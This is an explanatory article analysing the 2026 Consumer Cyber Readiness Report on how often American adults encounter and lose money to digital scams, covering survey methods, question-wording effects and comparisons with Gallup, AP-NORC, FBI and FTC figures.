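# The 2026 Consumer Reports survey on digital scams: nine in ten Americans have encountered one

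## What the survey asked and what it reported

The *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* covers how adults in the United States encounter digital scams, how many lose money to them, and what they do to protect themselves online. Consumer Reports, Aspen Digital and the Global Cyber Alliance published it on 1 October 2026. Its best-known finding is that 91 percent of American adults have encountered a scam or cyberattack attempt. Seventeen percent said they had lost money to one.

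A digital scam is an attempt to take money or personal information by deception over the internet, by text message or by phone. The publishers trace the problem to four conditions: reaching people through digital technology costs very little, regulators supervise payment platforms poorly, victims have few ways to report a scam and get a response quickly, and criminals can find a great deal of leaked personal data on the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers do not reach. A survey of individuals could not confirm this diagnosis, because respondents can report a message they received or a payment they made, but not why a criminal thought the message worth sending.

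### The publishers and the series

The data came from Consumer Reports, an independent nonprofit founded in 1936 and widely known for testing products. It also surveys millions of consumers each year and campaigns for consumer rights, according to its *Who We Are*. Aspen Digital is the technology and media programme of the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, and its work includes cybersecurity.

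Cyrus Vance Jr., then the Manhattan District Attorney, had spent years prosecuting online financial fraud and concluded that prevention was also necessary. In September 2015, his office founded the Global Cyber Alliance with the City of London Police and the Center for Internet Security, a cybersecurity nonprofit. According to Global Cyber Alliance's *Our History*, Vance committed $25 million in forfeited criminal assets to fund the work over five years.

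For the 2026 report, Consumer Reports ran the surveys, the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago carried out the interviews, and the report's three publishers reviewed the findings. None of the publishers is disinterested, since each works to make people safer online and would like governments and companies to do more about it. This seems a minor concern for the basic counts, because NORC collected the answers and Consumer Reports publishes its questions alongside the results. It matters more for the commentary, which includes calls for better policy.

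The series began as a study of security habits. Aspen Digital's *Consumer Reports and Aspen Institute Reveal Consumer Attitudes Towards Cybersecurity* (2022) announced the first edition on 4 October 2022 and named only two publishers. It highlighted results on passwords, app permissions and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text, on top of a password. The share of Americans using multi-factor authentication, for instance, rose from 50 percent in 2019 to 77 percent in 2022. The Global Cyber Alliance has been listed as a partner since the second edition, which Consumer Reports' *New Report* (2023) introduced. Each later edition has repeated some questions from earlier years so that the publishers can follow trends.

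The 2026 edition is the fifth, and like the first, it came out at the start of Cybersecurity Awareness Month, an annual October campaign. It still covers habits and privacy, but most of it deals with how common scams are, who is more or less vulnerable to them, and what alerts people to them.

### Two surveys in the spring of 2026

Two separate surveys stand behind the report, and both drew on AmeriSpeak, NORC's standing panel of survey respondents.

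The scam results come from the Cyber Readiness Survey, for which NORC interviewed 4,682 adults between 13 March and 10 April 2026. Consumer Reports designed this survey specially for the subject, and the sample is just over twice the size of the largest in any earlier edition (2,333 adults in May 2025). The margin of error, the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who was sampled, is plus or minus 1.91 percentage points for the full sample and wider for any smaller group, such as people who lost money.

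The second source is Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026), a monthly survey on several unrelated subjects. NORC interviewed 2,082 adults for the May edition between 7 and 18 May 2026, and the margin of error was 2.55 points. The questions on cyber readiness always came last, after questions about premium petrol, car owners' manuals, home printers, the energy use of data centres and the sale of personal data. They covered encrypted messaging apps, ad blockers, browser settings and confidence in the privacy of personal data.

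Aspen Digital's *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), a web summary that shares the full report's title, identifies which survey each result came from. Its main result from the May survey is that only 32 percent of adults felt confident that sensitive data about them, such as their Social Security number or health history, remained private, down from 48 percent in 2025. The share who were "not confident at all" nearly doubled, to 29 percent. These results show how people feel about their data, not how many people's data criminals have obtained, and they come from different respondents than the scam figures.

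The scam interviews ended nearly six months before publication, so the results describe what Americans had experienced by early April 2026.

### What counts as a scam, an encounter and a victim

The survey asked about cyberattacks and digital scams together. The 2026 report says little about the difference between them, but the previous edition, Aspen Digital's *2025 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2025), defined them together as people with bad intentions using technology to harm, steal from or deceive others over the internet. Its examples included breaking into computer systems, spreading viruses and tricking people into revealing personal information. The first two don't require deception, but most of the attempts listed in the 2026 survey do, so "scam" is a fair short name for them. The clearest exception is ransomware, in which an attacker locks a person's files and demands money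 to unlock them. Nine percent of adults said this had happened to them.

The survey counted people as having encountered a scam if they had encountered an attempt, whether or not it succeeded. Respondents saw a list of eleven types of attempt, plus an "other" option, and marked every type they had "ever personally encountered". Someone who recognized a spam text from a stranger and deleted it counts, as does someone who sent their savings to a fake investment adviser. The question set no time limit, so an email from fifteen years ago counts as much as one from last week, provided the respondent remembers it.

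The definition of a victim is much narrower. Consumer Reports counts people as victims if they lost money to a scam or cyberattack, even if their payment method later let them recover it. A woman who pays $80 by credit card for a jacket from a nonexistent shop is therefore a victim even if she disputes the charge and gets a refund. The survey does not count someone who typed a Social Security number into a fake government website but has not lost money so far, although that person may have the worse problem.

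Three kinds of crime come up often enough in the results to need their own names.

**Phishing** is sending a message that imitates a trusted sender to get the recipient to click a link or give up information. A typical text appears to come from a parcel company and includes a link for paying a small delivery fee. The link opens a copy of the company's website, and the criminal collects any card number the recipient enters there. The closest item on the survey's list is an email or text that pushes the recipient to open a suspicious link or attachment, which 77 percent of adults had received.

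In **an impersonation scam**, the criminal poses as an organisation or as someone the target knows. For example, a caller claims to work in the fraud department of a man's bank and tells him to move his savings to a "safe" account that the caller controls. The survey asked about the two forms separately. Fifty-five percent of adults had encountered a scammer posing as an organisation such as their bank or the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, and 36 percent had encountered one posing as a person they knew. Impersonation overlaps considerably with phishing, because a phishing message nearly always impersonates someone, and respondents could mark both.

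**Account takeover** is a criminal gaining control of someone's online account. Consumer Reports gives the example of a scammer who takes over a person's Facebook account and poses as the owner to scam other people. A friend who gets a plea for emergency cash from that account sees a familiar name and photograph, and perhaps years of real messages above it. The criminal may also use the account directly, as with streaming services, bank accounts and peer-to-peer payment services (apps such as Zelle or Venmo that send money directly from one person to another). About three in ten adults had lost control of at least one account to a criminal, and 14 percent had had a social media account taken over and used by a scammer. The survey covered takeovers separately from its list of scam attempts, so the 91 percent does not include them.

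The most common type, and the mildest, was an unexpected spam message from a stranger, which 78 percent of adults had received. Fifty-five percent had received a bill or invoice for something they never ordered, and about a third had been offered a fake online investment. Between a quarter and three in ten had encountered each of the remaining types: goods bought online that never arrived, goods that turned out to be counterfeit or deceptively advertised, fake requests for donations, and scammers who feigned romantic interest. Unlike the others in this last group, the two purchase scams are discovered only after the buyer has gone through with the deal.

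The survey then asked people who had encountered a scam attempt about the most recent one, including where it began. Email was the most common answer (29 percent), followed by text messages and messaging apps (18 percent), phone calls (11 percent) and social media (10 percent). Another 21 percent were unsure.

### The headline results

Each percentage in the table is a share of a group of respondents, called its base, which is not the same in every row. All the figures come from the Cyber Readiness Survey.

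| Result | Figure | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Had ever encountered at least one type of scam or cyberattack attempt | 91% | All adults surveyed |
| Had lost money to a scam or cyberattack, including money later recovered | 17% | All adults surveyed |
| Had lost money permanently | 10% | All adults surveyed |
| Had lost money but recovered it through their payment method | 7% | All adults surveyed |
| Median loss, before any recovery | $235 | Victims |
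| Said the most recent attempt used their personal details | 20% | Adults who had encountered any attempt |

The third and fourth rows, 10 percent and 7 percent of all adults, add up to the 17 percent in the second row who count as victims. The median loss was $235, meaning as many victims lost more than that as lost less. For victims who recovered their money, Consumer Reports used the amount they would otherwise have lost.

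The last row, on personalised scams that use details about their target, is the easiest to misquote. Among people who had encountered a scam attempt, one in five said the latest one was personalised, which is about 18 percent of all adults. This figure doesn't measure how many people have ever received a personalised scam, which could be a good deal higher.

Many accounts round 91 percent down to nine in ten, including the opening pages of Consumer Reports' full report and news stories such as *Online scams are so common, 9 in 10 Americans have encountered one* (Broderick, 2026).

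Consumer Reports (2026) used the word "targeted" in the headline of its press release, which has nine in ten Americans targeted by an attempt. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam*, which also attributes a surge in digital fraud to AI, uses the same word in its text. "Targeted" suggests that a criminal picked out a particular person. That happened to some respondents, but the 91 percent also includes anyone whose only experience was a spam message sent to a million phone numbers. *Scams are part of everyday American life* (Higginbotham, 2026), the announcement on Consumer Reports' innovation site, stays closer to the survey question by stating that 91 percent of Americans report having encountered at least one of the types of attempt the survey asked about.

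## Why the figure is 91 percent when it was 46 percent a year earlier

In April 2025, 46 percent of US adults told Consumer Reports that they had at some point encountered a cyberattack or digital scam attempt. By spring 2026, the share was 91 percent. Most of the difference, and quite possibly all of it, comes from a change in the question. Respondents in 2025 answered one general yes-or-no question, while those in 2026 marked every example they had encountered on a list.

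Two surveys can also disagree because they happened to reach different people, so the sample needs checking before the wording.

### How NORC found its respondents

For each of the two surveys, NORC drew a sample from the members of AmeriSpeak, its probability panel. NORC recruits panel members by picking home addresses at random and inviting the people who live there to join, and nobody can sign up on their own.

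Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, whose members answered an advertisement or joined a website that pays for completed questionnaires. The usual formula for the margin of error requires knowing each adult's chance of ending up in the panel, which nobody can work out for an opt-in one. These panels may also overstate how many people encounter scams. People who fill in paid surveys probably spend more time online than most, so they may see more scams, and someone who clicks through a list of scam types at random to collect the payment will almost certainly mark at least one.

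Pew Research Center (2025) also used a random sample for its survey on scams. Panel members could answer online or by phone with a live interviewer, and Pew weighted the results by party affiliation as well as by more usual characteristics.

Random recruitment still leaves some bias, because many households decline the invitation and some members skip surveys. Weighting corrects part of this. If renters make up 35 percent of adults but only 30 percent of respondents, for example, each renter counts as about 1.17 people and each owner as about 0.93. For its monthly surveys on the same panel, Consumer Reports weights by age, gender, race and Hispanic ethnicity, education, region, telephone status, and home ownership. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits. People who are wary enough to ignore a letter from a research organisation may well be wary of scammers too, and the panel would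 contain too few of them.

This kind of bias could raise or lower the 91 percent figure slightly, but it would have affected the 2025 survey in much the same way. NORC's methods for the monthly surveys hardly changed. It interviewed 120 of 2,158 people by phone in April 2025 and 125 of 2,082 in May 2026, with the rest answering online, and offered both surveys in English and Spanish. The 2026 scam survey used the same panel and also let people answer in more than one way.

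### What the margin of error allows for

For a simple random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent confidence level is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. If researchers drew many samples in the same way and put this margin around each result, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true share. The margin is widest when p is 50 percent, so pollsters usually publish that value for the whole survey. With 4,682 respondents it comes to 1.43 percentage points.

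Consumer Reports gives 1.91 points. The published margin is wider because the survey was not a simple random sample. When some people's answers count for more than others', the results depend more heavily on fewer people, and the sample carries less information than its size suggests. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, which is the square of the ratio between the two margins:

(1.91 / 1.43)² ≈ 1.78

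Dividing 4,682 by 1.78 gives an effective sample of about 2,630, meaning the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size. The same calculation for April 2025, when the published margin was 2.53 points, gives about 1,500. The 2026 survey therefore had more than twice as many respondents, but its effective sample was only about 1.75 times as large.

Calculated with the effective sample size, the margin of error is about 1.1 points for the 91 percent result, which gives a range of roughly 90 to 92 percent, and about 1.4 points for the 17 percent who lost money. These margins are approximate because the design effect varies somewhat from question to question, but they are close enough for most purposes.

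Results for smaller groups are much less precise. Roughly 800 respondents had lost money, and a percentage of that group can have a margin of error of 4 or 5 points. Dividing the group by age or payment method makes the margin larger.

The 46 percent from 2025 had a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The 45-point difference between the two years has a margin of less than 3 points, so chance in the selection of respondents can't explain it. The margin of error doesn't account for differences in question wording, however. The two results would not be comparable even if each survey had measured the answers to its own question very accurately.

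### A general question and a list

In 2025, Consumer Reports asked, "Have you ever personally encountered a cyberattack or a digital scam attempt?" and 46 percent said yes. It had asked the same question in April 2024 and got the same result.

Respondents first read the definition that the 2025 report later printed. It covered only what happens "over the internet", and its first example was hacking. Someone who gets scam calls on a landline could reasonably answer no, and so could someone who deletes fake parcel notices every few days but has never thought of them as cyberattacks.

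A person answering such a question has to decide what counts as a digital scam and then remember an example. The 2026 list made both steps easier. A respondent who saw an item about bills for things they never ordered didn't have to wonder whether a fake invoice counts, and might remember one they wouldn't have thought of when asked a general question.

The 2025 question also determined who was asked the follow-up questions. Anyone who answered no skipped those on losing money, where the attempt began, the methods the criminals used and account takeovers. This may account for part of the rise in reported losses, from 9 percent of adults in 2025 to 17 percent in 2026. It may also have lowered the 46 percent slightly, because regular survey-takers learn that a yes tends to bring more questions, and some may have answered no to finish sooner. The scam questions came last, after sections on thermostats,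 sending money abroad, non-stick cookware and product safety. This effect is probably small compared with that of the list.

#### How the list adds up to 91 percent

A respondent needed to mark only one item to count towards the 91 percent, so the total could not be lower than the 78 percent for spam from strangers, the most common item. Suspect links and attachments followed at 77 percent. If the two experiences had nothing to do with each other, about 95 percent of adults would have had at least one of them:

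1 − (0.22 × 0.23) ≈ 0.95

The actual total is lower than that, even counting all the other items. The same people tended to mark several types, while 9 percent marked none.

The spam item is the most questionable on the list. Spam from a stranger may be an attempt to start a scam or an advertisement for a real product, and Consumer Reports prints only a shortened version of the item's wording in its chart. Some of the increase could therefore come from counting things that are not scams.

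Without the spam item, the total would still be at least 77 percent, because that many people selected the suspect links. Without the links as well, it would be between 55 percent, the share who had received a bill for something they never ordered, and 91 percent. Calculating the exact total would require the individual answers.

Even the lowest of these totals is 9 points above the 2025 result. A false bill clearly fits the 2025 definition, which included any deceptive tactic used to commit a crime. So a larger share of people said they had encountered this one type of scam in 2026 than said they had encountered any scam in 2025. That is hard to explain unless many people who had encountered a scam answered no in 2025.

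#### A sign of the problem in the 2025 answers

The 2025 survey contains evidence that people were under-reporting. Shortly before the general question, Consumer Reports asked social media users what had happened to them on social media in the past 12 months. Forty-eight percent had received direct messages they suspected were scams. Since 84 percent of adults used social media, that is about 40 percent of all adults.

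A moment later, only 46 percent of adults said they had ever encountered a scam or cyberattack attempt of any kind. If that included everyone who had reported a suspicious direct message, only 6 percent of adults had encountered scams solely by email, text or phone, or solely more than a year earlier. That seems far too few. More likely, many people who had reported a suspicious message didn't think of it, or didn't think it counted, when they answered this question.

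None of this shows exactly how much the wording changed the figure. Researchers could measure that by giving a random half of one sample the old question and the other half the list. Because both groups would answer at the same time, any difference beyond the margin of error would come from the wording.

### Why "ever" cannot show a yearly rise

Both questions used the word "ever", so each measures how many people have had an experience at least once, which is a poor guide to how often it happens now.

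If both results were accurate and comparable, 54 percent of adults had never encountered a scam attempt as of April 2025. For the total to reach 91 percent, five in six of those people (45 of the 54 percentage points) would have had to encounter their first one within about a year. The share who had encountered one did not change between April 2024 and April 2025.

The 91 percent figure will not be much use for measuring future growth in scam attempts either. If criminals sent three times as many messages next year, the share of people who had ever received one could rise by at most 9 points. That share could also stay at 91 percent even if the number of attempts fell by half.

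Questions about a fixed recent period are better for measuring change from year to year, and the series includes one about suspicious direct messages. In both 2024 and 2025, 48 percent of social media users reported receiving them. This covers only one channel and two years, but it is a fairer comparison than 46 and 91 percent, and it shows no sign of a sudden increase.

Scam attempts may well have become more common between 2025 and 2026, but this survey can't confirm that, and it is no evidence that they doubled. CBS News opened its story on the report by describing digital fraud as "skyrocketing" because of AI, a claim that would need support from other data.

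### Where the latest attempt began

The new question also changed who answered the next one. In all three years, Consumer Reports asked people where their most recent attempt began. In 2024 and 2025, it asked only the 46 percent who had said yes to the general question. In 2026, it asked the 91 percent who had marked something on the list.

The first three columns of percentages below use these bases. The last two multiply the results by 46 and 91 percent to turn them into shares of all adults.

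| Where the latest attempt began | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2025, all adults | 2026, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 30% | 27% | 29% | 12% | 26% |
| Text message or messaging app | 20% | 30% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Social media | 23% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Phone call | 9% | 11% | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Unsure | 9% | 5% | 21% | 2% | 19% |

The share of all adults whose latest scam attempt came by text rose slightly, from 14 percent to 16. Among those who answered the question, the share fell from 30 percent to 18, because many more people answered and most of the additional respondents named something else or could not say. The same is true of social media.

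The rise in "unsure" answers fits the same explanation. People who answered yes to the general question in 2025 probably had a definite incident in mind, and 95 percent of them could say where it started. The list brought in people who had only half remembered a stray message. If the first group answered the same way in 2026, more than a third of the people added by the list did not know where their latest attempt began. This estimate is rough because the first group's experiences may also have changed.

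The earlier rise in the share for text messages, from 20 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, is more trustworthy because the 2025 survey used the same question and filter as the year before. Consumer Reports' *2024 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2024) had introduced the question. Aspen Digital reported increases in every age group, of 27 points among the youngest adults and 7 or 8 points in the older groups.

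Even so, the change was in the mix of attempts, not their number. Han (2025), in *Texting and message scams surge*, a report for a Philadelphia television station, told viewers that scam attempts were up more than 50 percent. The share of latest attempts that began by text had grown by half, but the share of adults who had encountered any attempt was 46 percent in both years.

The 10 percent for social media covers only each person's latest scam attempt, so it should not be read as the share of people who encounter scams there. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC asked about attempts over the past few years and let people name more than one platform. About four in ten of those contacted by scammers named Facebook or Facebook Messenger, about two in ten named WhatsApp, and a similar share named Instagram, according to Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few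 Victims Report Them?* (2026). The two surveys also classified Facebook Messenger differently. Consumer Reports' 2025 question listed it with text messages, so a scam that arrived there would not have counted as social media.

### What other surveys found

That poll is also the best outside check on the 91 percent. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) describes interviews with 1,133 adults between 19 and 23 February 2026, about three weeks before NORC began the Consumer Reports survey. The pollsters asked how often people received texts, calls, emails, or online messages or advertisements that they suspected were scams, rather than whether they had ever encountered a scam. Ninety-two percent received them at least once a month, and 58 percent every day.

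Anyone who receives a scam attempt every month has encountered one, so the lifetime share should be at least as high as the monthly share. It is one point lower, at 91 percent compared with 92 percent, but the margin of error for the 92 percent is about 2 points (the published margin for the whole poll is 4.0), so the two results are consistent. If anything, 91 percent looks slightly low for a lifetime figure, perhaps because people forget, or because AP-NORC also counted suspicious advertisements.

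The agreement is not fully independent, because both surveys used AmeriSpeak. If its members notice more scams than other adults do, both results will be too high. But the 2025 survey also used AmeriSpeak, so the comparison with its result is informative. In February 2026, 58 percent of adults reported suspected scam attempts every day, while ten months earlier only 46 percent had reported ever encountering one.

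AP-NORC also found that adults aged 60 or older were more likely than younger ones to experience scam attempts daily. The most common attempts were about package deliveries and banks, loans or credit cards. People can easily delete and forget such messages, so they may well not mention them when asked a general question about cyberattacks.

Other surveys give lower figures for daily attempts. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) put the share at roughly four in ten. U.S. News' *survey nearly half of americans receive scam messages every day* (2026) reports on 1,252 adults recruited through PureSpectrum, an online marketplace for survey respondents. The gap between 58 percent and four in ten is too wide to be chance. People's answers depend on what they count as an attempt, including whether they count messages caught by a spam filter or calls they didn't answer. The exact share is therefore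 uncertain, but in all of these surveys a large share of people report daily attempts.

Two surveys about the past year found that noticeably fewer than 91 percent of people had encountered scams. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026) found that 82 percent of 3,110 adults had. Bolivar (2026), in *Surge in scams and cyber exposure reshapes consumer risk landscape*, reported 69 percent from a survey for Iris Powered by Generali. That company sells identity and cyber protection and would have a commercial reason to prefer a high number, but its result is the lower of the two.

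| Survey | Respondents | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports, April 2025 | 2,158, probability panel | Ever, one yes-or-no question | 46% |
| Consumer Reports, March–April 2026 | 4,682, probability panel | Ever, list of types | 91% |
| AP-NORC, February 2026 | 1,133, probability panel | At least monthly | 92% |
| AP-NORC, February 2026 | 1,133, probability panel | Daily | 58% |
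| U.S. News, January–February 2026 | 1,252, online marketplace | Daily | Nearly half |
| Gallup, published June 2026 | US adults | Daily | About four in ten |
| GASA, published June 2026 | 3,110 | Past year | 82% |
| Iris Powered by Generali, March 2026 | 1,015, volunteer panel | Past 12 months, at least one type | 69% |

Asking about a shorter period should produce a lower figure than asking about "ever", because it leaves out people whose only encounters were long ago. But that can explain only a little of the difference here. If 92 percent of adults encounter an attempt every month, at least 92 percent must have encountered one in the past year, and the figures from both surveys are well below that.

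The rest of the gap must come from the questions or the samples. Iris counted people who had encountered at least one type of scam, so its total depends on which types it listed. On Consumer Reports' list, only spam from strangers and suspect links were above 55 percent, and a survey without two such broad items could easily end up near 69 percent. The sample may also matter. *Iris 2026 ICC Survey Highlights Consumer Gap* (Iris Powered by Generali, 2026) describes the respondents as voluntary members of an online panel, weighted by age, gender, region, race and education. Volunteers could report more or fewer scams than other people, and weighting by those five characteristics would not show which.

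The 91 percent figure is believable as a count of adults who can recall at least one scam attempt, under a broad definition that includes spam. It includes the 17 percent of adults who lost money and another 74 percent who encountered an attempt without losing any. Scripps News' *9 in 10 Americans have been hit by a scam. Have you?* (6 October 2026) applies "hit" to both groups, though the word suits only those who lost money. In a Scripps story published the same day, Broderick correctly wrote "encountered".

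## How many people lose money, and how much

Seventeen percent of adults have lost money to a scam or cyberattack. That is about 45 million people, based on the adult population of 267 million that Gallup uses in its calculations. About 27 million of them (10 percent of adults) never got the money back, and about 19 million (7 percent) recovered it through their payment method.

About 19 percent of adults who had ever encountered an attempt lost money (17 / 91), and about 41 percent of victims recovered it (7 / 17). Because the published percentages are rounded, the recovery share could be anywhere from 38 to 44 percent, and sampling error adds 4 or 5 points either way.

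The 19 percent is a share of people, not of scam attempts. Someone who receives one attempt a day for ten years and loses money to one of them counts as a victim, even though only about one in 3,650 attempts succeeded.

### The rise from 9 percent to 17

In April 2025, 9 percent of adults told Consumer Reports that they had lost money, the same share as in 2024. The share in the 2026 survey was 8 points higher. The margin of error for that difference is about 2 points, so chance can't explain it. But the 2026 survey also changed how it counted losses in two ways, and either could have raised the figure even if fraud hadn't increased.

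One difference between the 2025 and 2026 surveys is how they treat refunds. The 2025 survey asked, "Have you ever lost money to a cyberattack or a digital scam?" and offered yes or no. Someone whose card company reversed the charge within a week could reasonably have given either answer. The 2026 definition expressly includes people who got their money back. If all such people answered no in 2025, the earlier 9 percent should be compared with the 10 percent in 2026 who lost money for good, and that one-point rise is within the margin of error.

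The 2025 survey asked about losses only if people said they had encountered a scam. The 54 percent of adults who said they had not were not asked, and the 9 percent figure counts all of them as having lost nothing. If about 15 percent of them had in fact lost money, the true share of adults who had lost money was already 17 percent in 2025.

That many people could fail to mention a loss because not every loss feels like a cybercrime. A shopper who lost $40 on shoes that never came may remember it as a bad purchase and answer no when asked about cyberattacks.

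The evidence on which difference mattered more is mixed. The 2026 list added people to the encounter figure, many of whom could recall only a stray message. They should have lost money less often than the rest, which would have lowered the share of people with an encounter who had lost money. But that share was 19 percent in both 2025 and 2026. Without recovered money, the 2026 share is 11 percent (10 / 91), much closer to the expected drop. This suggests that counting recovered money accounts for most of the rise.

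AP-NORC's February 2026 poll suggests otherwise. In it, 17 percent of adults also said that scammers had tricked them into giving away money, and the pollsters stated no special rule for refunds. If people normally leave out money they got back, the result should have been closer to 10 percent, which is well outside the margin of error of about 3 points at this level. Perhaps many people count a refunded loss without being prompted, in which case the filter question did more to lower the 2025 figure.

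The 2026 report defines a victim but doesn't give the exact question about losses, so it is unclear whether everyone saw that question or only those who had marked something on the list. It is also unclear how buyers answered if the shop, rather than their card company, refunded them. More than a quarter of adults said they had bought something online that never arrived, and nearly all of them must have paid for it, yet only 17 percent counted as having lost money to any scam. Some of those buyers evidently answered that they had lost nothing, so the 17 percent may be too low even by the report's own definition.

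It is reassuring that both surveys found 17 percent, though they are not fully independent because both used the AmeriSpeak panel. AP-NORC also found that about a quarter of adults had given personal information to a scammer, a harm that neither figure includes.

### How many people lose money in a year

Consumer Reports asked about losses at any time in the past. The best recent source for a single year is Gallup, which asked 5,173 adults what had happened to them in 2025. It surveyed them online and by post in January and February 2026. The respondents belonged to Gallup's own probability panel, recruited mainly by dialling random phone numbers. The Stop Scams Alliance brought together the funders, which included JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta.

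The survey defined a scam as being deceived into losing money. This excludes most identity theft, as well as the theft of a card number without the owner noticing, but includes scams that begin with a phone call or a letter.

Six percent of adults, or about 15 million people, said a scammer had deceived them into losing money in 2025. Another 4 percent lived with someone who had lost money that way. Over their adult lives, 24 percent had lost money to a scam, and 10 percent had done so more than once.

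The 24 percent is 7 points above the Consumer Reports figure, too wide a gap to be due to chance. Offline scams may explain some of it. One woman who spoke to Gallup lost money to a fake job offer that came by mail, and she might well have answered no to a question about digital scams. But leaving out card theft should narrow the gap, so other differences in wording or in the two panels probably matter too.

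The share of adults who lost money in 2025, 6 percent, is also oddly large compared with the 24 percent who have ever lost money. If 6 percent lost money each year and no one lost money twice, the lifetime share would reach 24 percent in only four years. Repeat victims explain part of this, and scams may have become more common. But people probably also forget small losses from long ago, which makes the lifetime figure too low, or remember an older loss as having happened in 2025, which makes that year's figure too high.

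### Why the median loss does not give a national total

Victims in the Consumer Reports survey lost a median of $235. In Gallup's survey the median was $500, and half of the losses were between $125 and $2,000. Both surveys counted money that victims later got back. Gallup's higher median is to be expected, because Gallup asked each household only about its most costly scam of the year.

The mean loss in the same survey was $5,578, about eleven times the median. Five invented losses show how the two can be so far apart: $50, $100, $235, $1,000 and $30,000. The median is $235, and the mean is

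(50 + 100 + 235 + 1,000 + 30,000) / 5 = $6,277

These five people lost a total of $31,385. Multiplying the median by five gives $1,175, less than 4 percent of that total. If the largest loss were $3,000 instead of $30,000, the total would drop to $4,385, but the median would still be $235. A total depends on the mean, and in fraud a few very large losses largely determine the mean.

So multiplying 45 million victims by $235 to get $10.7 billion does not give a valid estimate of Americans' losses. Even with the correct mean, the total would include every loss people could remember, from any year, rather than one year's losses.

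Gallup had what it needed for an annual estimate, namely the share of adults who lost money in 2025, the number of adults, and the mean loss:

0.058 × 267,241,508 × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

The mean here is lower than $5,578 because it leaves out losses by other people in the respondent's household.

The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion, because the estimate depends on only about 300 respondents who had lost money themselves. If one of them had lost $300,000 more, their mean loss would have risen by about $1,000 and the national estimate by about $15 billion.

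Gallup describes the $68 billion as a minimum because it asked about only one scam per household and did not count losses by children or teenagers. These omissions lower the figure, but the survey recorded each household's costliest scam, so the ones it missed were smaller. The uncertainty from the sample could easily be larger than the losses left out.

### What people report to the FBI and the FTC

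Official totals are based on complaints rather than a sample. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints made in 2025 to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where people and businesses can report online crime. Reported losses totaled $20.877 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024.

Fraud accounted for 85 percent of the money lost to cybercrime, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Investment scams alone cost victims $8.6 billion across 72,984 complaints, or about $118,000 per complaint. Phishing and similar tricks led to far more complaints (191,561) but much smaller losses.

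The FBI's list of the costliest crimes includes another $3 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or senior colleague and persuades a company to send money to the wrong account. These are mostly company losses, which a survey of individuals would not include.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate database called the Consumer Sentinel Network. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to a congressional committee, put the 2025 total at 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses, up from 2.6 million reports and over $12 billion in 2024. Nearly 180 sources contribute to the database, including the FBI's complaint centre, so adding the FTC and FBI totals would count some losses twice.

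| Source | Losses covered | Median | Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | Adults' losses at any time | $235 | Not published | Not published |
| Gallup | Costliest scam in each household, 2025 | $500 | $5,578 | $68 billion (individuals only) |
| FTC | Fraud reports, 2025 | – | About $5,300 per report | $15.9 billion |
| FBI | Online crime complaints, 2025 | – | $20,699 per complaint | $20.9 billion |

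The last two means divide the total money lost by all reports, including those from people who lost nothing, so the mean among people who lost money must be higher. In 2024, 38 percent of people who reported a fraud to the FTC said they had lost money, up from 27 percent in 2023.

Among people aged 60 and over, the median reported loss in 2024 was $900 (FTC, 2025), nearly four times the Consumer Reports figure for all victims. The mean was about $22,000. Losses above $100,000 made up only 5 percent of this age group's loss reports but 68 percent of the money lost.

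People are more likely to report a loss when it is large. Gallup found that victims reported 3 percent of scams under $125 to the FTC or the federal government, 11 percent of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20 percent of those of $2,000 or more. These rates are rough because only 59 respondents described a scam that had reached a federal agency, but the pattern is unsurprising, since few people will fill in a government form over a small loss.

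Official data overrepresent large losses because victims are more likely to report them. Suppose there are 1,000 scams, with losses below $125 in a quarter of them, between $125 and $2,000 in half, and above $2,000 in a quarter, roughly as in the survey. At these rates, victims would report about 8 of the small losses, 55 of the middle ones and 50 of the large ones to the government. Large losses would then make up 44 percent of reported scams, though they are only a quarter of all scams.

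According to the FTC, the median loss among people aged 80 and over was $6,000 when someone else, such as a relative or carer, filed the report, compared with $1,650 for the age group as a whole.

The official figures show losses rising, which the Consumer Reports survey can't show. Much of the rise comes from large losses rather than a general increase in victims. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of older adults reporting losses of more than $100,000 rose from 1,136 to 5,125, while reports of losses under $10,000 rose by 39 percent. The FTC gives the same explanation for the growth in its totals across all ages. Changes in people's willingness to report could also account for some of the rise.

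### How $20.9 billion becomes $148 billion

Most victims never contact a federal agency, so the true total must be higher than either official figure. The most widely advertised estimate is $148.2 billion for 2025, from the July update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026). The federation is an advocacy group that is suing Meta over scam advertisements and wants stricter rules for social media platforms. A high figure helps its case, but its method is easy to check:

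$20.877 billion × 7.1 ≈ $148.2 billion

The first number is the FBI total. The multiplier comes from a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, in which about 14 percent of financial fraud victims had reported the crime to law enforcement. The reasoning is that if one victim in seven reports the crime, true losses are about seven times reported losses (1 / 0.14 ≈ 7.1).

This applies a 2017 rate to 2025. More importantly, the rate covers reports to any law enforcement agency, while the dollar figure comes from complaints to one FBI website. Someone who went only to the local police would count towards the 14 percent but not the FBI total. In Gallup's survey, 18 percent of victims went to state or local law enforcement and only 7 percent to federal law enforcement. AP-NORC found a federal rate of 15 percent, though its question also covered people who had given away only personal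 information.

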